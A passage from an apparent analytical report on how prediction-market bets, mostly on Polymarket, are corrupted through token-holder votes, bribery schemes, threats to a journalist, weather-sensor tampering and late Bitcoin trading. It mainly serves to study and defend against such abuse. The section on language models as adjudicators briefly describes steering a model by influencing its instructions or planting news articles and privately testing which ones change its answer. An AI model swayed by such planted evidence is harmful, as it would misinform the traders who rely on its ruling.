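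The Times of Israel suggested that someone in government circles with access to secret information was supporting the price. The suspicion rests partly on a bet made on 7 April, when 25xp spent $18,000 on shares that would pay if the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire that day, and made $200,000 when they did. But nobody has shown who owns the account, whether the owner had inside information, or what the owner hoped to gain from a higher Netanyahu price. IsraelInfo notes that the allegation is impossible to prove because even Polymarket does not know who is behind the nicknames.

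A trader who honestly thought the market overreacted to polls would also have bought after each fall, as 25xp did. The price recovery on 26 June shows that a $20,500 purchase could move this market, but not why the buyer made it.

The election also gave no sign that the purchases had left the price of Netanyahu shares too high. IsraelInfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* reports that before voting began in October, the market gave him a 27.5 percent chance of becoming prime minister and his rival Gadi Eisenkot 56 percent. The first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, and the odds reversed overnight. If 25xp still held the shares, they had probably become profitable, whereas a manipulator who props up a price above its true value should expect to lose money. One election cannot show that 27.5 percent was the wrong forecast.

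Other concerns about betting on the same election have emerged since. Perl (2026), in *פולימרקט בבחירות בישראל*, an article in the business newspaper Globes, describes a study that found a small number of users held most of the money bet on the election. In one case, two accounts drove a price from 0.7 cents to 6.65 cents. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Polymarket probes suspicious bets on Netanyahu's Likud victory*, Polymarket is also investigating bets on Netanyahu's performance by hundreds of new accounts, some of which reportedly cashed out more than $100,000. That inquiry is separate from the allegation that someone propped up his price in the summer.

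## Token holders who vote on how bets are settled

A trader who pushes a price away from the truth usually loses money when the bet pays out. She can avoid that loss if she can change the settlement, the step at which someone declares the outcome and the winners collect. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome when traders dispute it. These voters may also hold shares in the outcomes they judge.

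Suppose the true answer is "no" and "yes" shares have fallen to two cents. Someone who buys 100,000 of them for $2,000 and gets the vote to go "yes" collects $100,000. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this trade as a direct incentive to corrupt a settlement. Shares in the wrong answer get cheaper as the truth becomes more obvious, so the possible profit grows.

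### From a proposal to a vote

Each market's written rules give an end date and a source for the result, such as an official announcement. When the result seems clear, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Polymarket then gives anyone two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final and each winning share pays $1. A first dispute starts a second round of proposals, and a dispute in that round sends the question to UMA's token holders. They have a day or two to debate the evidence on Discord, a chat service, and about two days to vote. A proposer who was wrong or too early loses the bond.

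*SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2026) contrasts Polymarket's method with Truthcoin, a 2014 design that relied on a vote to decide outcomes. Polymarket holds a vote only when people disagree, which saves a lot of work. However, the proposer's bond is the same for a small market as for a large one. If a false outcome would earn the proposer $100,000, she can expect to profit even with only a 1 percent chance that nobody objects. The system therefore depends on other traders to watch for false proposals, and on the vote that follows their objections.

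To vote, token holders must deposit their tokens, which UMA calls staking. *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system UMA introduced in 2023, sets the penalty for a wrong or missed vote at 0.1 percent of the voter's deposit. UMA shares the penalties among those who voted for the winning answer. An answer wins only if at least 5 million tokens vote and 65 percent of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the question goes to another round of voting.

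### Why agreement pays

Under these rules, a vote is "wrong" if it differs from the winning answer. Nobody checks the winning answer against the evidence afterwards. If 65 percent of the stake backs a falsehood, the honest voters pay penalties to the liars.

Take a voter with $100,000 of staked tokens in a vote that splits 80 to 20. She loses $100 if she votes with the minority and gains $25, her share of the minority's losses, if she votes with the majority. Voting with the majority therefore leaves her $125 better off than voting against it. If she is certain that the others will vote truthfully, her expected gain from voting truthfully rather than falsely is also $125. If she thinks there is only a 55 percent chance that they will, it falls to $12.50. Once she expects most of them to vote for the false answer, she does better by voting for it too.

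Like UMA's voters, the plumber's customers in Jurca and Faltings's scheme earned money by agreeing with one another. The customers judged from their own experience what others were likely to say, while UMA's voters can use public evidence. If a news agency reports that a team won, each voter expects the others to have read the report. Public evidence is a less reliable guide when the market's rules are vague, or when a few people hold so many tokens that the other voters worry about how those few will vote.

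Suppose the same voter owns 10,000 shares in the false outcome, worth $10,000 if it wins. With a $125 margin, voting for it makes sense if she thinks her vote has more than a 1.25 percent chance of deciding the result. A voter with 40 times the stake would risk $5,000, but her vote would also be much more likely to decide the result.

### The Ukraine minerals bet

In March 2025 Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The price of "yes" jumped from 9 percent to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). Ukraine had not agreed to a deal, but someone proposed "yes" as the answer, others disputed it, and UMA's token holders voted to approve it. They could have voted "too early" instead of "yes" or "no".

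CoinDesk traced a "yes" vote to an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was one of the five largest stakers. The website Web3 Is Going Just Great blamed a large holder for swaying the result (*Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). But if UMA's published thresholds applied, this account could not have won alone, because "yes" needed at least 3.25 million tokens. The other 2 million or so may have belonged to the same person under other names, to voters who misread the rules, or to voters who expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for opposing it.

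CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) describes an open quarrel between the two companies' users. CoinDesk reported that Polymarket conceded on Discord that the result was unexpected and that the market had settled too soon. Polymarket denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds, stood by UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules.

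UMA defends its system by saying that voters can't see one another's choices. Each voter first submits a coded version of her vote and reveals the vote itself a day later. According to Asianet Newsable, UMA argues that this makes bribery impossible to verify. The delay does stop voters from copying a large holder's ballot while voting is open. But the votes are visible once revealed, so a briber who pays afterwards can see who did as he asked.

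It is unclear whether anyone had a large outside incentive in this case. CryptoRank wrote of a "$7M gain", but $7 million was the market's trading volume, which is much more than a winner could take home. CoinDesk found that no participant seemed to have made a large sum from the episode. The vote produced a false result, but the evidence does not show that anyone paid for it.

### Vague questions and bought votes

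In other disputes, the voters could honestly disagree about what the question meant. A 2025 market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put its trading volume at more than $200 million. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, without a tie. The voters chose "no", and angry traders complained that a small group had imposed its own definition of a suit. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

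Two disputes in June 2026 were also about wording. In one, Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold some before the market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, so voters had to decide whether the date of the sale or of its announcement counted. The ruling was "no", and Liu and colleagues cite a July report that traders sued Polymarket over it.

The other market, with $345 million at stake by its headline figure, concerned peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported on 15 June that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. A result needs 65 percent, so together they could have blocked any answer, but they would have needed another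 15 percent to impose one.

Vague questions and bought votes need different remedies. Clearer wording would have helped with the suit, the bitcoin sale and the peace deal, but it would have done little for the minerals market, where no agreement existed under any ordinary reading. But vague wording also makes votes cheaper to buy. When the honest answer is uncertain, a voter risks less by choosing the one that suits her bet, and nobody can show afterwards that she lied.

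Disputes are uncommon, and most of them concern timing. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, August 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1 percent. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. About 54 percent ended in "too early", 25 percent in "yes", 19 percent in "no" and 2 percent in "unknown". Even so, disputed markets accounted for $972 million in trading by late October 2025, according to Wen and colleagues.

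Polymarket can add a clarification to a market's rules after trading has begun, but it is not allowed to change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications. Most applied to questions that nobody had yet proposed an answer to, so they came early enough to prevent some disputes. UMA's voters are supposed to take clarifications into account, but the published rules set no separate penalty for ignoring them. Clarifications also give Polymarket's staff some influence over who wins, so any bets they hold become a concern.

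Newer versions of UMA's software can restrict who may propose an outcome. This should reduce premature proposals, which cause more than half of the votes. The security firm OpenZeppelin describes contracts for Polymarket in which an approved account completes undisputed settlements, while disputes still go to the token holders. Polymarket also now settles bets on short-term price movements with an automatic price feed, so no one votes on those. None of these changes prevents a token holder from voting on a market in which she has a bet.

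### How much stake a market needs

Liu and colleagues propose a system in which voters who back a false result can lose everything they committed to the vote. Their central condition is that the stake needed to control a vote must be worth at least as much as the gain from a false result. If controlling the vote takes a fraction α of the committed stake, and a false result is worth π, then

committed stake ≥ π/α.

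If an attacker stands to gain $5 million and needs 65 percent of the vote, voters must commit about $7.7 million to make the attack unprofitable. The attacker would then need to control $5 million of that and would lose all of it, which cancels the gain. If voters had committed only $6 million, the attacker could control the vote with $3.9 million, lose it, and still come out $1.1 million ahead.

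UMA instead penalizes whoever loses the vote, so an attacker who wins pays no penalty. To deter such attacks, UMA relies on the fall in its token's price that a corrupt result would cause. But the attacker's loss from that fall has no fixed relation to her gain. If the price fell by 20 percent, an attacker with $3.9 million of tokens would lose $780,000, whether the false result had earned her $100,000 or $5 million.

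#### Using the same stake twice

A separate deposit for every market would be expensive, so Liu and colleagues let voters commit the same money to several markets at once. However, this can make an attack profitable. Suppose voters commit the same $1 million to two markets, each of which offers a $600,000 gain from a false result. Corrupting only one market would lose money, because the voters needed to control it would forfeit $650,000. But the same voters can corrupt both markets, gain $1.2 million and lose their deposit only once.

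The protocol therefore divides each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to what they have committed. It then adds up each voter's shares across all the markets and checks that the total does not exceed her deposit. In this example the two markets require $923,000 each, or $1.85 million together, so the protocol would postpone one of them. Liu and colleagues prove that if every market and every voter passes these checks, no group of voters can profit from corrupting any combination of the markets.

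#### Who reviews the voters

The penalty requires someone to decide that the vote was false. After a vote, the winners of the bet collect immediately, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a period. During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second adjudicator, called the second tier. If it finds that the winning answer was false, the original settlement stands, but the voters who backed that answer forfeit their stake, which compensates the traders they harmed.

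The proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt result in time and that the second adjudicator always decides correctly. If either step failed half the time, an attacker's expected loss would halve, and the $5 million market would need $15.4 million. The second adjudicator also becomes the obvious target for bribes. Liu and colleagues call this tier trusted and do not model bribes to it.

The proof also requires a limit on the attacker's gain. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues use open interest, the value of all bets still waiting for a result, as this limit. But Polymarket's open interest doesn't include a matching bet that a trader may have on another exchange, or a business interest in the outcome. The proof further assumes that each market has a correct answer that voters can find from public evidence. It therefore doesn't cover cases like Zelenskyy's jacket, where a second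 adjudicator would have no sound basis for taking anyone's deposit.

#### What it costs to attract voters

Checking evidence takes time, so the protocol offers a fixed reward that voters share in proportion to their stake. With a $10 reward, a voter who supplies a quarter of the stake gets $2.50 and will take part if checking costs her less than that. Deciding whether a given reward can attract enough voters is computationally hard in general. Liu and colleagues use a simpler method that ranks voters by their cost of checking per dollar of stake and adds each one whose share would cover her cost.

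They tested the method on 3,029 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed before June 2026, using the deposits UMA's voters held at the time. They assumed values for the costs of checking, because voting records do not show them.

| Average cost of checking a market | Reward that was enough for 99% of admitted markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20, with help from AI | about $20 |
| $1, for five minutes' work | about $120 |
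| $4, for twenty minutes' work | about $480 |

The highest reward is less than one forfeited $750 bond. It is low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. Very few people then make the decision, which is safe only if the second adjudicator would actually confiscate their money.

The table leaves out 24 markets whose requirements exceeded the total stake of all UMA voters. By this estimate, a false result in any of those markets was worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote. The problem has grown as the dollar value of the staked tokens has fallen. The total stake was too small for a hypothetical $5 million market on some of the dates Liu and colleagues examined. They suggest sending such markets straight to the second adjudicator.

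### A bribe that may cost nothing

The stake condition compares an attacker's gain with what the attacking voters lose, but an outsider may be able to win their votes by paying far less than that loss. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains how in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised the attack against SchellingCoin, a scheme that pays each voter a reward P for agreeing with the majority.

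Suppose P is $100 and the true answer is "no". The briber promises each person who votes "yes" $101 if "no" wins and nothing if "yes" wins.

| Your vote | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | $100 | $0 |
| "Yes", without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| "Yes", with the bribe | $101 | $100 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting "yes" whatever the others do. If all the voters do so, "yes" wins, the scheme pays them $100 each, and the briber doesn't have to pay any of the $101 bribes. The construction company in the flood example, by contrast, had to pay its advisers even when the bribe worked. The voters don't need to believe that the briber will succeed, because he has promised to cover their loss if he fails. They only have to trust that promise, which he can guarantee by placing the money in an automatic contract.

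One of several defences Buterin considers is to let the next round of voting decide who earned rewards in the current round. The briber would then have to corrupt every later round too. But if he showed that he would pay to corrupt one future round, voters in the rounds before it would have a reason to cooperate with him.

Larger deposits are a simpler defence. Paul Sztorc, who designed Truthcoin, proposed that minority voters should lose more when the vote is close, up to their whole deposit. If 1,000 voters had each deposited $10,000, the briber would have to promise each "yes" voter about $10,100, and he would need about $5 million in reserve in case he narrowly lost. The attack would still cost him nothing if it succeeded, but few people could credibly promise that much.

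The voters might also coordinate to take the briber's money while still settling the bet correctly. If 51 percent voted "no", the true answer, and 49 percent voted "yes", "no" would win and the minority would collect the bribe. But each "no" voter could earn a dollar more by switching, and if enough of them did, "yes" would win. Buterin doubts that voters could keep to such a plan.

UMA's penalties are small enough for a small bribe to offset them. In a 65 to 35 vote, a voter with $100,000 staked is about $154 better off on the winning side. Her tokens might also lose 20 percent of their value, or $20,000, after a corrupt result. But if her vote has only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result, an extra $20 would compensate her for that risk. If all the voters have staked $20 million in total, the same drop would cost them $4 million, but each would bear only a small part of the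 loss she helps cause. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes this argument about the people who maintain blockchains. Spreading votes among many small holders can therefore make the votes cheaper to buy, even though it protects against a single large holder.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the plain scheme may be somewhat resistant to these bribes. Buterin accepts that the scheme may work in practice if enough voters are honest regardless of the money, and notes that Bitcoin has survived with the same theoretical weakness. In a second essay, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he argues that a large enough attacker can still exploit such systems.

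### Arbiters who also trade

In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) assume that the people who settle a bet may have money on it. They first replace the all-or-nothing payout with one proportional to the share of arbiters who report "yes". If seven of ten do, each "yes" share pays 70 cents. One arbiter can then move the payout by only 10 cents, whereas a deciding vote in an ordinary market can move it by a dollar.

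An arbiter with 1,000 "yes" shares still gains $100 by falsely reporting "yes". To offset this, the market uses peer prediction, paying each arbiter for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. If an arbiter owns n shares and there are m arbiters, honesty is her best choice when

k ≥ 2n/(m × δ),

as long as the other arbiters are honest. Here k sets the size of the payments, and δ measures how much her own finding tells her about what a colleague will report. For a clear question, such as who won a basketball championship, δ is close to 1. At 0.8, k has to be $250. For a vague question, such as whether a candidate told a lie in a debate, δ might be 0.2, and k rises to $1,000. An unclear question therefore makes it more expensive to keep interested arbiters honest.

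The payments come from trading fees, which also limit how many shares an arbiter can buy. With a 5 percent fee, nobody has a reason to let a share's price fall below about 4.8 cents, so a $1,000 budget buys at most 21,000 shares. Without the fee, an arbiter might buy a million shares in a nearly hopeless outcome for a tenth of a cent each and then vote for it.

Freeman and colleagues calculate that fees of about 5 percent could cover the payments if questions are clear and no arbiter accounts for more than about 2 percent of the money traded. That result assumes each person trades once. If an arbiter can trade repeatedly, she might buy all her shares at the lowest price, and a similar fee then protects only against an arbiter with about 0.1 percent of the money traded. Adding arbiters does not reduce the total cost, because each one's payment shrinks along with her influence, as it did for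 the flood advisers.

The limit on each arbiter's spending is the weakest assumption, because someone confident of swaying a result could borrow money to bet on it. Freeman and colleagues would therefore assign arbiters to markets only after trading closes, to keep them from choosing which bets to corrupt. UMA's voters, by contrast, know in advance that any disputed Polymarket question may come to them. Freeman and colleagues' design also doesn't rule out arbiters coordinating on an uninformative answer that pays them more than honesty does.

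### Language models as adjudicators

A language model might replace the voters, since it owns no tokens and places no bets of its own. Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed markets and let them search for information published before UMA's decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's final result in 89.6 percent of cases. This measures agreement with the voters, whose results may be wrong, so a model that settled the minerals bet correctly would have been marked wrong.

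*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used a better test because its 1,189 questions came from Kalshi, an American exchange whose own staff, rather than token holders, settle its bets. When three models voted separately, their combined answer was right 83.4 percent of the time, only one percentage point better than the best model alone. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, because some dropped correct answers in response to confident arguments from others. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so an article that misleads one may well mislead all three.

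Kota used small or older models, and current ones would probably do better. Even so, when the three models agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47 percent of questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. He suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

Letting models settle the easy cases would keep voters' own bets from biasing those rulings, but it would create new targets for anyone with money on the result. A trader could try to influence whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions, or pressure the news sources it reads. If the model is public, she could test in private which articles would change its answer. Human adjudicators would still handle the questions on which the models disagree, and a dishonest ruling is hardest to prove when the evidence is unclear.

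## Reporters and instruments whose records decide bets

UMA's voters and Kota's language models settle bets by reading evidence that somebody else produced, such as a newspaper report. The reporter has usually never heard of the bet. She has posted no deposit and earns no fee for being right, so the exchange controls none of the m in the inequality g > d × m. Her job, her reputation and the law may still keep her honest, but the bet can give many strangers a reason to change what she wrote.

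### A missile outside Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that it had hit open ground and hurt nobody. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if the debris caused damage. "No" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

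About $200,000 was at stake when the day ended, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Then a Discord user noticed that the Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes, and others suggested that the explosion came from an intercepted missile. Traders bet another $7 million while UMA's token holders debated the question.

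Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes the messages he received. The first, on the day of the strike, politely asked him to correct his report, saying that only an interceptor fragment had fallen. He replied that hundreds of kilograms of explosives had gone off, and that a fragment would not normally cause such an explosion. More requests followed, and a forged screenshot circulated that seemed to show him promising a correction. A journalist at another outlet asked him to change the report as a favour to an acquaintance. When confronted, the acquaintance admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian.

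Just after midnight on 15 March, someone calling himself Haim gave Fabian half an hour to change the report. Haim wrote that if Fabian made Haim's group lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" him, but that Fabian could instead end the matter "with money in your pocket". Later messages mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and counted down the minutes he had left.

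Fabian did not change his report. He went to the police, who began an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer Fabian's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or prevent such threats. Web searches found no report of an arrest.

Fabian was confident that a warhead had landed, because of the size of the blast and because the military had told him so. On 16 March a military spokesperson had nothing to add. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, the military later confirmed that nobody had intercepted the missile.

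He did consider giving in. "Because it doesn't really matter", he remembered thinking, before he decided that the bettors would come back with more demands. Small facts like this one are easy to corrupt because few readers would notice the change and the reporter's reputation would hardly suffer. But the bet made changing this one valuable. Two accounts stood to win about $400,000 each from a "no", so if a changed report had raised the chance of "no" by 30 percentage points, it would have been worth about $120,000 to each of them. Others stood to win even more from a "yes", including one trader who would win $1.6 million.

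Threats can also be cheaper than bribes. A briber usually has to pay if he succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to act on it only if it fails. Miller's bribe for SchellingCoin voters also had to be paid only if it failed. A city can set its budget high enough to make bribing its advisers unprofitable, but this doesn't stop someone who never intends to pay.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

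Polymarket also takes bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, it settled them using readings that the French weather service, Météo-France, took at Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reports that the readings came from a single sensor near the airport's perimeter.

On the evening of 6 April the temperature reading suddenly rose by 4°C. On 15 April it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then climbed to 21.9°C within 12 minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the day's high. Bets on the two days' temperatures totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris that month.

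Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an account called xX25Xx staked $119 on a higher temperature on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. Its shares therefore cost about half a cent each. The bet was 20 times the account's typical stake, and the owner later deleted the account. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) puts the winnings from both spikes at about $34,000, but Euronews gives roughly the same sum, almost €30,000, for 6 April alone.

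Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings at the airport, was among those who alerted Météo-France. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. It cited physical findings on one of its instruments in a statement to DL News. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. Polymarket did not respond to questions about the bets, and Engadget found no indication that it had made anyone return their winnings.

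The physical findings are good evidence of tampering, and no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April. But nobody has publicly established who did it or whether the winning bettors were involved. The popular story that someone used a hair dryer began as speculation on internet forums, where others suggested a lighter. The police and court officials declined to comment, and web searches show no later arrest or charge. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, but its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) describes the order as action against the promotion of unlicensed gambling, which ANJ had been looking into since 2024.

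If the owner of xX25Xx did heat the sensor, Polymarket could have taken only the $119 stake as a penalty. The possible harm to other people was much greater, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. Hallali warned that a mistake in the data can be dangerous.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Traders can corrupt a bet on an asset's price without threatening anyone or tampering with an instrument, by buying or selling the asset to move its price. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 per "up" share if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. Someone who holds "up" shares can win the bet by buying enough Bitcoin just before the close to raise the price to that level.

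In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such trades by combining Polymarket's public trading records with data from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Their main sample runs from July 2025 to 8 April 2026, so they could compare trading before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. It covers 16,073 five-minute contracts and about 243,000 Polymarket accounts.

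After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in those close contracts reversed within the next ten seconds. Price changes caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that many of these traders were not acting on information about Bitcoin.

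Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of contracts whose final burst of trading was largest relative to the rest of the period. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins in other contracts | Underdog wins when a large burst backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
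| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

These figures show that large late trades can overturn a nearly settled bet, but any large trade would do this, whatever its motive. The main evidence of intent is the timing, the concentration in close contracts and the reversal. Dai and colleagues also consider whether dealers who had sold "up" shares were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. They reject this because dealers would have bought gradually, and would have needed almost no protection once a bet was nearly decided.

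They estimate that 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the contracts with large bursts, about $10,000 each, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. This estimate is less secure than the price evidence. They label an account a manipulator if it took part in at least five of these contracts and made at least $2,000 in them, so the group probably includes some lucky traders. Removing these winners from the ordinary traders also makes the remaining traders' results look worse. The total leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the manipulators lost on their Bitcoin trades.

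Polymarket took its price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges and uses medians to limit the effect of any one source. But when the price is higher on Binance, traders buy on other exchanges and sell on Binance, which quickly raises the price on the others. A trader who pushes up the price on Binance therefore also moves the prices that were supposed to limit the effect of that push.

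#### A longer period or an average price

Dai and colleagues propose making the contracts longer or settling them on an average price. In their model, orders arrive one at a time before the manipulator's final push. With more orders, the price is more likely to have already moved too far for one push to change the result. If 30 percent of orders come from informed traders, the push can decide the bet 50 percent of the time after one earlier order, 15 percent after ten and 7 percent after twenty.

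Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits the prediction. The final imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7 percent when that contract settled, with no detectable reversal. The contract was the most heavily traded of these contracts before the five-minute version appeared, so low stakes do not explain the difference.

On 14 August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over 60 seconds, a change it had announced on 30 July, a month after the first version of the study appeared. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, underdogs with less than a 10 percent chance won 27 percent of the time when a large burst backed them. In the 79 days from 14 August, they won 2.5 percent of the time, close to the 2 percent in other contracts. The reversals also disappeared, and Dai and colleagues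 found no sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute.

After the change, equally large bursts still occurred in 6.2 percent of contracts, down from 10.3 percent, so many of the bursts in the original sample were probably ordinary trading.

### Paying people not to interfere

Economists call it outcome manipulation when a trader changes the event they bet on. They have studied it mostly inside companies, where employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time can also delay it. The US Congress stopped a proposed market on terrorism because of the worry that terrorists might profit by betting on their own attacks.

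Suppose a company runs a market under the quadratic rule with b at $100, and an employee lowers the forecast of success from 80 to 50 percent. He gains $39 if the project fails and loses $21 if it succeeds, so failure is worth $60 more to him. The company could cancel this with a bonus for success. The bonus has to be $160, enough to cover the worst case, in which he lowers the forecast to zero, because a bonus that depended on how far he lowered the forecast would pay him to lower it further.

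Every employee who could harm the project needs such a bonus. If 50 employees each trade once at forecasts near 80 percent, a successful project costs the company about $8,000 in bonuses. Without the bonuses, a market that opened at 50 percent could lose at most $25. Shi, Conitzer and Guo showed in 2009 that schemes can avoid rewarding harmful actions, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of participants. They proved that this kind of overpayment is unavoidable in the worst case.

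Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, show that ordinary pay can sometimes make these bonuses unnecessary. In their model, two employees decide each week how hard to work on a project and then trade on whether it will succeed. If hard work brings them a large enough reward outside the market, they work hard and report honestly. If hard work is burdensome enough, they slack off, as they would have without the market, but still report honestly. The market can distort their behaviour when working and slacking are equally burdensome.

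In the example above, slacking that lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points is worth $6 to the employee with the $60 stake. A reward of more than $6 for working hard would outweigh that gain. This depends on the employer noticing who works hard, which Di and colleagues assume happens at once.

Neither solution suits a public betting site. Polymarket can't pay a bonus to everyone who might walk up to a weather station, and a bonus for one outcome would not help when bettors want different readings. Polymarket also doesn't know whose behaviour to watch.

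### Making a record harder to corrupt

Requiring several sources to agree helps if corrupting one leaves the others unaffected. Polymarket could use the median of three weather stations, so that a tamperer would have to heat two of them. Switching from one airport's station to another's doesn't add this protection. News reports are harder to combine because outlets often repeat each other. Sources may also disagree without anyone corrupting them, as Fabian's report and the military's daily summary seemed to. The bet then goes back to the voters.

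Averaging over time would have helped in Paris, where a few minutes of false readings could set the day's high. If a sensor reads 5°C too high for 12 minutes, its average for the hour rises by only 1°C. On 15 April that would have raised an evening average from about 17°C to 18°C, still below the afternoon's peak. Averaging can't be used for a missile strike, because it is a single event.

Position limits reduce what any one account can gain. A limit on stakes would not have stopped a $119 bet, so the limit would have to apply to winnings. Even with winnings limited to $1,000 per account, someone could have made the same profit with 22 accounts. Stopping trading at the end of the day being bet on would be simpler. In Fabian's case, this would have kept the amount at stake near $200,000, but instead it grew by $7 million while people argued over his report.

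Bans remove the incentive entirely where they work. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats "corruption-prone event contracts" as a regulatory concern alongside insider trading and manipulation. American law already requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the Paris bets were on Polymarket's overseas exchange, outside American regulation. In March 2026, partly in response to bets on the Iran strikes, two Democrats in Congress introduced the BETS OFF Act, which targets offshore platforms that break the law and bets on sensitive government operations. Such a ban might not cover bets on the temperature in Paris, and Americans can already reach the overseas exchange by disguising their location.

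Criminal law can impose penalties far larger than a bettor's stake. If the police catch one tamperer in ten, deterring a gain of $21,000 takes a penalty that the tamperer would pay more than $210,000 to avoid, and a prison sentence may be enough. American prosecutors have shown that they can find the people behind Polymarket accounts. They charged a soldier over bets that made more than $400,000 (ABC News, *DOJ arrests soldier who made $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal*, 2026) and a Google engineer over bets that made more than $1 million (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). In both cases they allege misuse of inside information. Tampering is harder to prosecute, because investigators must connect the winning account to whoever threatened the reporter or touched the sensor, and the account holder and the tamperer may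 be different people in different countries.

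## Banks that reported their own borrowing costs

Each working day, a group of large banks reported what it would cost them to borrow. The average of their reports, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), determined who paid whom on contracts that the same banks had signed. The banks therefore had a stake in what they reported, whereas Fabian had no stake in the bet on his missile report, so the bettors who wanted him to change it had to threaten him.

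### The question and who used the answer

The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran LIBOR and chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 banks for major currencies such as the dollar. According to *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (Leggatt, 2025), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on two traders' convictions, each bank had to state "the rate at which it could borrow funds, were it to do so" by accepting offers from other banks just before 11 a.m. It gave a separate rate for each length of loan, from overnight to 12 months. The bank usually had not borrowed on those terms that morning, so the submitter, the employee who sent in the figure, had to estimate it from recent loans, prices in related markets and what brokers were saying.

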